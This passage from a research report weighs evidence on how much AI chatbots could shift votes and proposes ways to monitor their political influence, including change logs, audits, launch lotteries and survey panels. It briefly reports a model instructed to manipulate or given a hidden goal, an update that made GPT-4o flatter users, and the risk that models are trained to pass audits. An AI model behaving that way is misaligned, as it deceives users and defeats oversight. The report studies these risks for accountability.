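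Another problem with relying on a shared default lean is that it is weak. GPT-4o's ordinary summaries of two historical events left readers only 2.5% of the scale more liberal than Wikipedia did. The larger effects come from chatbots instructed to argue for one side, and these chatbots have no common direction unless a single organisation controls them. A forecast that takes its direction from ordinary assistants and its effect size from instructed ones would combine two properties that no one has tested in the same chatbot.

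### How long the effects last

The chatbot experiments put persistence at between 26% and 57% after about a month and 14% after five to ten months. The highest figure comes from Chen and colleagues, who reached about two-thirds of their participants again. For the first week, which matters most late in a campaign, the nearest evidence is research on partisan news. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, ran two experiments on whether regulators should break up big technology companies. Participants read two articles or watched a video clip, with material from MSNBC in favour, from Fox News against, or about food or grocery shopping. They then picked which of nine companies they would break up, and answered again about a week later. These are the differences from the group that got the non-political material:

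| Material | Companies, straight away | Companies, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| MSNBC articles | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Fox News articles | −0.21 | About zero |
| MSNBC video | +0.49 | +0.23 |
| Fox News video | −0.31 | −0.11 (could be chance) |

Some of the effect clearly lasted a week, but the table doesn't show precisely how fast it faded. The MSNBC articles seem to have become more persuasive with time, but that increase is probably noise, because only 38% of the people in that experiment came back. In an earlier experiment on legalising marijuana, the effect of one Fox News article also appeared to grow, from 0.13 standard deviations at first to 0.21 about two weeks later, while an MSNBC article had no detectable effect at any point.

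The premise that effects last until people vote is reasonable for a conversation in the final days of a campaign but doubtful for one in the spring. Voters who go through their ballot with a chatbot the night before an election only have to remember its answers until the next day.

### Whether repeated use adds up

People use an assistant many times, so the effect of one conversation might be only a small part of the total. The marijuana experiment tested this for news by giving some participants a partisan article in each of two weeks. Baum and colleagues found no sign that two articles had more effect than one, but the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference because its estimates were so imprecise. The 95% range for two Fox News articles ran from −5 times to almost 6 times the effect of one article.

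They calculated that even a stripped-down experiment would need about 12,000 people to distinguish the effect of two doses of Fox News from that of one, on the optimistic assumption that the second dose works as well as the first. They concluded that experiments can't realistically settle whether effects accumulate. This seems too pessimistic for chatbots. The number of participants needed falls with the square of the effect, so if a conversation had twice the effect of the article, about 3,000 would be enough, and the largest British chatbot study had more than 42,000.

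*Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of more than 30,000 turns of conversation between language models and 770 Italian adults, who took part in four waves and reported after each session how much it had persuaded them. It can show whether people become more or less receptive over repeated sessions. To measure how persuasive effects accumulate, researchers would also have to randomize how many conversations each person has.

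The best evidence on sustained exposure comes from television. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers, who watched about 14 hours of its prime-time programmes a week. They offered a randomly chosen 40% of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that this group averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly four weeks in September 2020. The researchers used weekly quizzes to check that they were watching.

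The paid viewers became more supportive of voting by mail, less likely to believe that Democrats were stealing the election with fraudulent ballots, and more critical of Donald Trump. Their views on policing, climate change and race hardly changed, and they trusted Joe Biden no more than before. Two months after the payments stopped, most had returned to watching Fox News, and their opinions had reverted.

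More than 20 hours of viewing therefore had almost no lasting effect once people returned to their usual channel. This is compatible with a Fox News effect that showed no sign of fading over several years, because the viewers in the rollout studies never had to stop watching. Broockman and Kalla describe partisan coverage as constantly replenishing its audience's beliefs.

To illustrate replenishment with invented numbers, suppose that a week of viewing moves a person by 1 point and that a fifth of the accumulated effect fades each week. The total rises towards 5 points and levels off there, because the weekly loss then equals the weekly gain. Even a year of viewing therefore has only about five times the effect of a single week. If the person then stops watching, less than 1 point is left after eight weeks. If each further week of viewing adds less than the one before, as in an older experiment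 that Baum and colleagues cite, the total levels off below 5 points.

For chatbots, this makes habitual use more important than how long the effect of any one conversation lasts. If a campaign reaches a voter once in March, the effect will probably be gone by November. But an assistant that someone consults about the news every week could sustain a modest effect indefinitely, if its slant stayed the same and the person kept trusting it.

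### What rival campaigns do to each other

The most discouraging evidence for anyone who hopes to sway an American general election is in Kalla and Broockman (2017), *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. They combined the existing field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, along with a few natural experiments, and estimated the average effect on people's choice of candidate:

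| Type of election and timing | Average effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 pp | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 pp | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 pp | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primaries | 4.51 pp | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 pp | 1.44 to 5.03 |

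According to the first row, campaigns persuade about one voter in 800, or at most about one in 175. Kalla and Broockman added nine studies of door-to-door conversations by an experienced canvassing organisation in 2015 and 2016 to test whether better contact would persuade more voters. The average effect in those studies was also zero. The evidence for ballot measures is much firmer than for primaries, where a few small studies with very large effects raise the average.

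Kalla and Broockman argue that the effect is zero because voters near a general election have already heard whatever they care to know, and most of them decide by party label. Ballot measures and primaries lack that label, and months before an election voters have not yet heard as much. Opposing campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain the zero in these experiments. Most of them randomly chose which individuals to contact, and the opposing campaign didn't know who they were, so it couldn't have directed its response at the contacted group alone.

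If they are right, the argument about AI has a bigger problem than cancellation. Two opposing chatbots of equal strength would cancel out in the national result, but even a party with the country's only chatbot might move very few votes in October. The American chatbot experiment fits the second and third rows of the table because it had an immediate effect well before polling day, which had mostly faded by the follow-up.

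There are two reasons not to assume that the zero effect carries over to AI. First, AI systems were clearly more persuasive than professional canvassers in typed conversations, so a weak result for canvassers doesn't guarantee one for chatbots. Second, Kalla and Broockman report an exception, in which the canvassing organisation ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which kinds of voters responded and then concentrated on them, with some success in some states. A company with millions of users could run such tests far more cheaply, although the uniform response to the 2016 advertisements suggests that there may be few especially responsive groups to find.

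### Advertising across a county border

A natural experiment gives a somewhat larger estimate than the field experiments. American campaigns buy television advertising for whole media markets, groups of counties that receive the same local stations. Fayette and Shelby counties in Illinois are neighbours with about 22,000 people each, but they are in different markets, so their residents see different numbers of political advertisements. Neither county is big enough to influence what a campaign buys. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) compares many such pairs in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012.

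Where the average person saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, the gap between the candidates' vote shares shifted by about 0.5 pp. That is roughly 0.25 pp of vote share, the unit of the Fox News estimates. The persuasion rates range from 0.01% to 1.1%. Total advertising had almost no effect on turnout, and only the imbalance between the two sides affected the result, so when both campaigns buy more advertisements, the effects cancel out.

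Much of the effect seems to have come from changing which party's supporters voted. Spenkuch told Kellogg Insight, in *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time*, that advertising is about "getting your own supporters off the couch and to the polls". If so, the advertising study largely agrees with Kalla and Broockman on conversion, though they found no reliable sign that persuasive contact increases supporters' turnout either. An effect of 0.25 percentage points also falls within the range in the first row of Kalla and Broockman's table, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to from their headlines.

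The border estimate is also a rare check on survey experiments. If each advertisement moved votes by 0.7 percentage points, as in the 2016 experiments, and the effects lasted and added up, 22 extra advertisements would move the vote by about 15 percentage points. The border estimate is about one-sixtieth of that. People at home look away, the effects fade, and the twentieth advertisement probably adds less than the first.

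Dividing the pro-Harris chatbot's 2.1 points by sixty would leave less than 0.04. That discount is too large, because someone who asks a chatbot a question is paying attention to the answer, and the 0.7 is also a shaky estimate. The comparison is still a good reason to expect chatbots to change votes much less than they change survey answers, but nobody knows how much less.

### An illustrative calculation

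The premises can be combined in a rough calculation, which is an illustration and not a forecast:

shift in vote share = reach × persuasion rate × share not yet persuaded × persistence

| | Lower example | Higher example |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 15% | 60% |
| Persuasion rate | 4% | 10% |
| Share not yet persuaded | 50% | 50% |
| Persistence | 57% | 57% |
| Shift in vote share | 0.17 pp | 1.7 pp |

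The lower example combines figures from settings that don't quite match. The 15% is the share of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes, the 4% is roughly the pro-Harris chatbot's net rate, and the 57% is the share of an effect on views about college fees that remained after five weeks. People who read news summaries have not spent six minutes with a chatbot openly arguing for a candidate, so even this example may overestimate persuasion.

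The higher example describes a possible future, because its reach of 60% is more than the share of American adults who use chatbots for any purpose. Its 10% rate is similar to the share of participants in Canada and Poland who moved to the chatbot's candidate.

The two shifts depend heavily on the assumed persistence. They fall to 0.08 and 0.8 percentage points with the 26% from the presidential experiment instead of 57%, and to 0.04 and 0.4 points with the British 14%.

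Both examples assume that every conversation favours the same side. If a quarter favour the other side with equal success, the shift halves, to about 0.09 and 0.9 pp. If half do, the shift is zero, however persuasive the chatbots are and however many people use them. But the two sides' chatbots may not be equally successful. If half the users in the lower example talked to a chatbot with the pro-Harris rate of 4.2% and half to one with the pro-Trump rate of 2.3%, Harris would gain about 0.04 pp.

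Conversations can also change many people's votes without changing the result. If the effect in the higher example were split evenly between the sides, each would persuade 0.86% of voters, and the net shift would be zero.

Positive spillovers would add to whatever effect is left after cancellation. If every ten people a chatbot persuaded went on to persuade two others, the lower example would rise from 0.17 to 0.21 pp and the higher from 1.7 to about 2.1 pp. The large spillovers from Rwandan hate radio are a poor guide, because they probably depended on armed groups and public coordination. Nobody has a comparable figure for votes and private chats. The spillover could even be negative, if friends talk people out of what a chatbot told them.

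### What a match with Fox News would mean

The lower example falls short of the 0.4 to 0.7 pp that Fox News added in towns that got it, and the higher one is well above that range. Inputs that match the range are easy to find, such as a 4% persuasion rate with a reach of 35% to 61%, or a 10% rate with a reach of 14% to 25%. The earlier calculation for the 2026 midterms gave the same 0.17 pp as the lower example, but it assumed a smaller audience and no fading. Because such different assumptions can produce the same estimate, the estimate is little evidence of which assumptions are true.

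The Fox News estimate compares votes that people actually cast, so it already includes the effects of forgetting, arguments with neighbours and other channels. The chatbot calculation has to add each effect separately, and it omits those that nobody has measured.

The mechanisms may differ too. Fox News could have worked largely through habitual evening viewing that got conservative non-voters to vote. The chatbots' 4% comes from people who changed their stated choice after one short exchange, often in response to facts they hadn't heard before.

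Two effects of equal size could therefore change differently over time. An effect that depends on habit should grow as the audience grows, as it did in Martin and Yurukoglu's model of cable news. An effect that depends on unfamiliar facts should be largest the first time someone hears them and shrink as the same facts appear elsewhere.

### Where the analogy is strongest and weakest

The comparison with broadcasting works best where people trust a single dominant provider whose answers consistently lean to one side. A government that controlled its country's assistants could create these conditions, much as state television did for Russians who couldn't receive NTV. No rival would offset the assistants' influence, and regular use would renew it before it faded.

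Trust matters because disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes the chatbot less persuasive, as in the experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Users who took a provider's chatbot for a neutral reference work would not resist it in this way.

The type of contest also matters. Campaign contact, NTV and the chatbots all had larger effects where voters had little information, as with ballot measures, minor offices and new parties. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points compared with 5.4). If one provider dominates and the choice is unfamiliar, a shift at least as large as the one Fox News produced is quite plausible.

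An American presidential election with several competing assistants is nearly the opposite case. Nearly everyone knows the candidates and the parties, contact late in a campaign has had an average effect of about zero, and users who dislike one assistant's answers can ask another. Rival campaigns would also have chatbots of similar quality. Even 0.17 pp is probably too high there, because it assumes all the conversations favour the same candidate.

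## What monitoring the evidence supports

DellaVigna and Kaplan could estimate the effect of Fox News years later because old cable listings and election returns still existed. Chatbots leave no comparable record. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that if nobody asked a chatbot a question last month, nobody can find out now how it would have answered then. Without records from the time, researchers could miss a real effect on votes or be unable to show that there was none.

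### What the rollout studies had on file

| What to record | Source for older media | Equivalent for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Who was exposed, and when | Cable listings, reception maps, viewing diaries | Launch dates by region, counts of actual users |
| Which way the content leaned | Programme transcripts | Saved answers to fixed questions |
| What people did afterwards | Election returns, court records | Returns, turnout records, repeated surveys |
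| Effects on people not exposed | Violence in villages near those with reception | Surveys of users' households and friends |

Monitoring should record who uses an AI system as well as who has access to it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which Alibaba gave some customer-service workers access to an AI assistant. Using the assistant cut the time workers took to identify a customer's problem by 32.3%. Records of access alone would have shown a drop of about 8%, because many workers who had the assistant didn't use it.

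### One release date for everyone

OpenAI released ChatGPT to most of the world at once on 30 November 2022, so there was no comparison group like Brook, the invented town without the new channel. A simple before-and-after comparison could not separate ChatGPT's effects from those of everything else that happened that winter.

Researchers have looked for substitutes for Brook. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compares activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites and on mathematics forums. This comparison is reasonable for programming questions, which are much the same everywhere. It wouldn't work for an election, because changes in Russian or Chinese opinion are weak evidence of how Americans would have voted without ChatGPT.

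### Reddit after ChatGPT's release

Another substitute is the same season a year earlier. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, collected 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum and compared the change around 30 November 2022 with the change around the same date in 2021. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by counting phrases that one party favoured in speeches to Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "gas prices" for Republicans.

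After the release, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved about 0.003 points in the liberal direction relative to the year before, and comments by conservative-leaning authors moved about as far in the conservative direction. Scores are so close together that a shift this size would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Hostility and toxicity fell slightly. The shift in slant was about four times larger among less active authors, whose comments also became longer and more predictable, which suggests they were using a language model. Replies that looked machine-written tended to echo the slant of the post they answered. Wang and colleagues attribute the polarization to this tendency to agree, and stress that they measured posts, not beliefs.

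The growing distance between the two sides may be an artefact of how the study sorted commenters. Wang and colleagues classified people as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to November 2021, a period that includes the "before" months of the comparison year. Suppose someone wrote two comments that autumn that happened to sound liberal. The study would count them as liberal-leaning, but their later comments would probably be more moderate. In the comparison year, both sides would seem to drift towards the centre after 30 November because the sorting period had ended. A year later there would be no such drift. Subtracting one year from the other would then make ChatGPT appear to push the sides apart even if it had no effect.

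Two of the study's results fit this explanation. The effect was largest among people who wrote little, and the artefact should be largest there too, because a few comments are a poor guide to anyone's politics. Wang and colleagues also ran a placebo test with a false release date six months earlier, and less active authors shifted by a similar amount in the opposite direction. The artefact should reverse in that test, because the sorting period covers the "after" months of the comparison year. Sorting authors by comments from before September 2021 would show how much of the polarization remains.

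The fall in hostility doesn't depend on the sorting in this way, but the US midterm elections could also explain it. They were held on 8 November 2022, with none in 2021, so people may have become less hostile once the vote was over. The reliability of the tool for detecting machine-written text is also doubtful. It gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being written by a human, although nine of the study's twelve months came before ChatGPT existed.

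### Bans, outages and updates

When a government blocks a chatbot, as Italy's data protection authority did at the start of April 2023, researchers can compare people there with people in other countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing software roughly halved for two business days, from a base of about 2.4%, and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky call this a 50% fall in output, but that overstates the effect because the programmers' total activity did not clearly change.

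Italy's ban on ChatGPT reduced exposure to generative AI by an unknown amount. Italians turned to tools that disguise a user's location, and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, stayed available. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. None of this research measured political attitudes.

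Outages make a cleaner comparison because users can't anticipate them. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compares each five-minute interval during 21 full ChatGPT outages in American trading hours with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. In related research, outages reduced share trading by roughly 10% of average volume, according to Singapore Management University. This method suits decisions that people make within minutes. It could provide evidence about votes only if an outage occurred while many people were filling in their ballots.

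Studies of model updates have mostly measured what users think of the chatbot. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) compares online posts by users of AI companions before and after OpenAI released GPT-5, and complaints and questions about the change jumped after the release. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) follows Reddit users' opinions through several releases. A better opportunity for political research came in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI withdrew it after a week, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). Researchers could have tested whether a more agreeable chatbot makes people more certain of their politics by surveying the same users before, during and after that week, but there seems to be no such survey.

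Google's AI search summaries are the closest parallel to the spread of cable, because they reached countries at different times. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) uses this to compare search traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in German and French. However, language is only a rough guide to where readers live, and even a staggered launch can have an unclear start date. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) dates the main launch to 15 August 2024, when the summaries expanded internationally, but they had been available to Americans since 14 May. About two and a half months of the "before" period therefore included people already exposed.

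Some chatbot launches also coincide with changes already under way. Indicator reports that volunteers wrote fewer fact-checking notes on the social network X in the three months after Grok launched there, but this does not show that Grok caused the decline. There seems to be no published study that uses the release, ban or failure of a chatbot to estimate an effect on votes or political attitudes.

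### Logs and audits

A dated public log of changes to a chatbot would serve the same purpose as the old cable listings. The dates have to be exact because changes can be brief, and a monthly check could have missed everything that happened with Grok in July 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI told the chatbot that month to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. According to The Decoder, which summarised tests by the *New York Times*, Grok said on 8 July that the number of genders was potentially infinite. By 11 July, when xAI added an instruction not to trust mainstream media blindly, Grok said there were two. On 15 July the company restored an earlier set of instructions.

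The log should record the time of each change, the model version, the full standing instructions, any changes to filters or search sources, and the regions and share of users affected. Anthropic and xAI have published standing instructions for their chatbots, so publishing them is feasible. A company that fears helping people evade its safeguards could deposit the text with an independent archive and publish only the time of the change.

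Outsiders also need to test the models' answers, because logs are reliable only if the company is honest. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly asks models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and records how often they refuse. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing text about Israel much more often. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion pills while Texas legislators were passing a bill on the subject. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues don't know the reasons, and the refusals might have come from an automated filter rather than a political decision.

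Refusal is also a crude measure, because a model can answer every question and still favour one side. Cen and colleagues therefore saved full answers to fixed questions throughout the 2024 campaign. Such an audit must distinguish real changes from random variation in a model's answers, and Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. Asking 12 models each of Cen and colleagues' 12,606 question versions 20 times would produce about 3 million answers per round. Using only their 573 basic questions would reduce this to about 138,000.

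Three additions would make such audits more useful:

- Auditors should test the product the public uses. A version of Grok for businesses ran without the July instructions and gave much more neutral answers, so an audit of that version would have missed the shift.
- They should include simulated users with a political history. *AI Pandering* tests chatbots with invented users and examines how answers adapt to each user's politics, which questions from a blank account would not reveal.
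- When answers change, researchers should show the old and new versions to randomly chosen readers, as Karell and colleagues did with history summaries.

### A lottery for launch dates

Companies often release a feature to some users before others. If they chose the order of regions by lottery, researchers could compare regions that got the feature early with those that got it later. Cable companies made the same kind of comparison possible by accident, but a lottery would improve on it because chance alone would decide which regions went first.

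Researchers have already randomized a feature of a large platform. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned active American users of X to either an algorithmic feed or a chronological one. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed held more conservative opinions. The experiment had 4,965 participants, and the shift in policy priorities was 4.7 percentage points, according to the Australian university QUT.

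Randomizing individuals measures the effect on users but misses what they pass on to others. A lottery in two stages could measure both:

1. Assign some regions to get the feature early for everyone, some for half of users and some for nobody.
2. In the regions where half get it, choose those users at random.
3. Compare users who were left out in those regions with users in regions where nobody has the feature. Any difference is spillover.

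The lottery should decide only *when* people get something the company already plans to release, such as a memory of past conversations or a new search tool. Randomly giving voters a slanted assistant before an election would be indefensible. The delay also has to be long enough to detect slow changes, like those that followed the arrival of Brazilian soap operas, so giving everyone the feature within a week wouldn't work.

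### Counts and panels

Launch dates show when chatbots became available, but researchers also need to know how many people in each region used them for politics. Anthropic's monthly totals by state made the study of the 2026 primaries possible. Better figures would count people as well as conversations, cover every large provider and appear weekly during a campaign. To protect privacy, companies could withhold small totals and add a little random noise to the rest. Publishing 2,013 instead of 2,000 for a county would hardly affect a regional comparison, but it would help hide whether any particular resident was included.

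Public collections of chats are a poor substitute. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used language models to classify 4.3 million conversations from three such collections. Political content appeared in 3.3% of conversations on a free service whose users had agreed to release their chats, and in 18.7% of conversations that people had chosen to share by link. Neither figure describes chatbot users in general. Of the political messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, and only 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued.

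Such records can still show how events change what people type. Zu compared conversations just before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 election for Donald Trump. The share of American political conversations in which the user took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points, with no clear change elsewhere. The analysis also found a rise at a false cut-off six hours earlier, so the exact timing of the change is uncertain. The result shows an effect of the election on conversations, but the records don't show whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

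Measuring how conversational AI affects opinions and voting requires a panel, a group of people whom researchers survey repeatedly. Members would agree to share their chats, answer questions about candidates and issues every month, and let researchers check public records of whether they voted. Researchers have to recruit members before a launch to get a baseline. The panel should also include some members' partners or friends, because a persuaded user may persuade them too.

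A panel combined with a lottery could test whether several conversations have more effect than one. Without a lottery, a panel has the same weakness as the Mexican election survey, because users' views may already have been changing.

### How many people it takes

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 0.5 percentage points, within the range of the Fox News estimates, between two equal groups in which about half support a candidate. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of people needed in each group is

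n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups, and d is the difference between them. With both shares near 0.5, the bracket is about 0.5, so n ≈ 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.005², or about 157,000.

| Difference to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 pp | 1,600 |
| 2.1 pp | 8,900 |
| 1 pp | 39,000 |
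| 0.5 pp | 157,000 |
| 0.17 pp | 1,360,000 |

An ordinary poll with 1,000 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. A poll of that size that finds no difference between chatbot users and others is no evidence against an effect as large as that of Fox News.

Surveys can do better in two ways. One is to measure each person's preference both before and after the launch. If the two answers correlate at 0.9, which is plausible when most people stick to their party, adjusting for the first answer reduces the required sample from 157,000 to about 30,000.

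Researchers could also run the lottery only among people who use chatbots for politics. If a national shift of 0.5 points came entirely from the 8% of adults who asked chatbots about the midterms, their votes would have moved by 6.25 points, and about 1,000 people per group would be enough to detect it. A more realistic effect among users is the pro-Harris chatbot's 2.1 points, which would take 8,900 people per group to detect. A large company or a well-funded group of universities could run a study of that size.

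Election returns cover every voter, so they have no sampling error, but counties swing differently for many other reasons. If those swings have a standard deviation of 3 points, which is an assumed but reasonable figure, a lottery among counties would need about 565 in each group to detect an availability effect of 0.5 points. That is possible, because the United States has a little over 3,100 counties. Detecting an effect of 0.17 points would take about 4,900 per group, which is more than the country has.

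The problem is worse if counties are not assigned by lottery, because vote swings in neighbouring counties are correlated. DellaVigna, Imbens and colleagues found that the usual margin of error can then be half its true size. Correcting for that would raise the number of counties needed per group from 565 to about 2,260, and the groups together would again need more counties than the country has. Election returns can therefore detect a large effect of a staggered launch, but detecting the smaller effects that seem more likely will require surveys of users.

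### Tests of persuasion and manipulation

Researchers can also test a chatbot's influence directly. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) note in *DeliberationBench* that some influence is welcome, as when a chatbot explains a policy someone had misunderstood. They therefore use deliberative polls as a standard of good influence. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. They had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six ordinary models that were not told to persuade, then compared the changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls.

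On average, the chatbots shifted people's views in similar directions as the polls had. But deliberation had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, and the chatbots did not narrow it. The six models had nearly the same effects.

Hewitt and colleagues propose the test as a monitoring tool, and repeating it after every major update could reveal a broad change. It is much less suited to elections. None of the 65 proposals is a choice between candidates, and half of the 12 topics concern chatbots themselves. A model that slanted its answers about one candidate could still match the polls on tax and energy.

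Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. Its nine studies covered public policy, investments and food supplements, and involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a Gemini 3 Pro model instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Others talked to one that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and a third group read one-sided information cards.

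In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the instructed model's messages contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the other model's. Both models persuaded more people than the cards did, but neither was clearly more persuasive than the other. **Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to measure political influence.** In the conversations about investments and supplements, the instructed model had more effect on some measures. Results in India usually differed from those in the United States and Britain, so safety test results from those two countries may not hold elsewhere.

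Google published results from these studies when it released Gemini 3, and other developers should do the same. But a company that tests its own model chooses the topics, the comparison group and what to report. Chen and colleagues put models from four companies through the same conversations, which makes it much easier to tell whether one differs from the others. An ongoing testing program would need that common procedure, outside researchers to run it and a follow-up after a month. It would still measure what a model can do in a session with paid participants, so it can't replace records of ordinary use.

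### Company policies and legal duties

The large developers have all said how they want their chatbots to handle politics. According to Metaxa and Engler, Anthropic seeks "political even-handedness" and has published its automated test for it, OpenAI emphasises objectivity, and Meta wants its models to explain both sides of a dispute. Google at first restricted Gemini's answers about the 2024 elections in the United States and India, and has since moved towards presenting both sides. These aims cover the chatbots' answers and don't oblige the companies to give researchers launch dates or usage counts.

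European law covers manipulation more directly. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal or deceptive techniques, or exploits people's vulnerabilities, when it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A mild slant in accurate answers would probably not fall under this ban. The act's high-risk category includes systems intended to influence how people vote, a description that fits a campaign's chatbot better than a general assistant. Developers of the largest models can also sign the act's voluntary code of practice, which commits them to assessing and reducing the risk of harmful manipulation.

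The Digital Services Act is the more useful EU law for access to data. It lets approved researchers request internal data from designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study risks that include effects on elections. AI summaries in Google Search and Grok's public replies on X fit these categories more easily than a standalone chatbot, which the law covers only if it counts as a platform or a search engine. Researchers can request only data that a company has kept, and they can't use the law to make a company stagger a launch.

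The United States has no comparable right of access. Metaxa and Engler cite a review by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, that found state bills on election misinformation from chatbots but no enacted law. They want legislators to protect researchers who audit AI systems from lawsuits, because some social media companies have sued to stop similar work. Of the legal changes under discussion, this may burden companies least, since it only requires them not to interfere with auditors.

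### Privacy, cost and political misuse

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and immigration papers, so collecting those conversations for monitoring could do more harm than a slight slant in the chatbots' answers. Of these measures, logs and audits involve no user data, and the company can keep regional counts to itself until it has combined and blurred them. Only the panel needs actual conversations, from adults who agree to share them and can withdraw. People who agree will differ from those who refuse, but comparing the panel's chatbot use with the regional counts would show part of the difference.

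Cost limits what universities can do, though it limits the audits less than it might seem. Assuming each answer costs one cent, a weekly round of 138,000 answers costs about $1,400. Surveys cost far more. Assuming $10 per completed interview, surveying two groups of 8,900 would cost $178,000 per wave, and surveying two groups of 157,000 would cost more than $3 million. That is a good reason to concentrate the surveys on users and a few planned launches instead of continually polling the whole public.

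Political misuse is harder to prevent. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed treating "undisclosed ideological objectives" in chatbots as possible consumer fraud. The Present Age's *Trusting Chatbots with Our Ballots (At the Worst Possible Moment)* (2026) argues that this would let the government of the day decide what counts as ideological. It also notes that Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to four companies after their chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. In *Hijacking algorithmic bias*, Cohen and Toch (2026) studied how conservative users on X adopted the language of algorithmic bias through their own "experiments" with ChatGPT. An official could similarly pick from the thousands of answers in an audit to support a claim of bias.

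A single score for bias would make this worse, because there is no agreed neutral point to measure from. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training models to be truthful gave them a left-leaning tilt, so forcing every model to the centre could make some answers less accurate. Auditors can avoid choosing a centre by reporting how answers change over time and differ between users. They can also publish every answer, so that others can check whether a complaint rests on a few selected examples. They should keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, or developers could train models to pass the audits. Several independent groups should run the audits, preferably in more than one country, so that no government controls all the evidence. None of this would stop an official from threatening a company over an unwelcome answer, but if the company then changed its chatbot, the audits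 could show what had changed and when.
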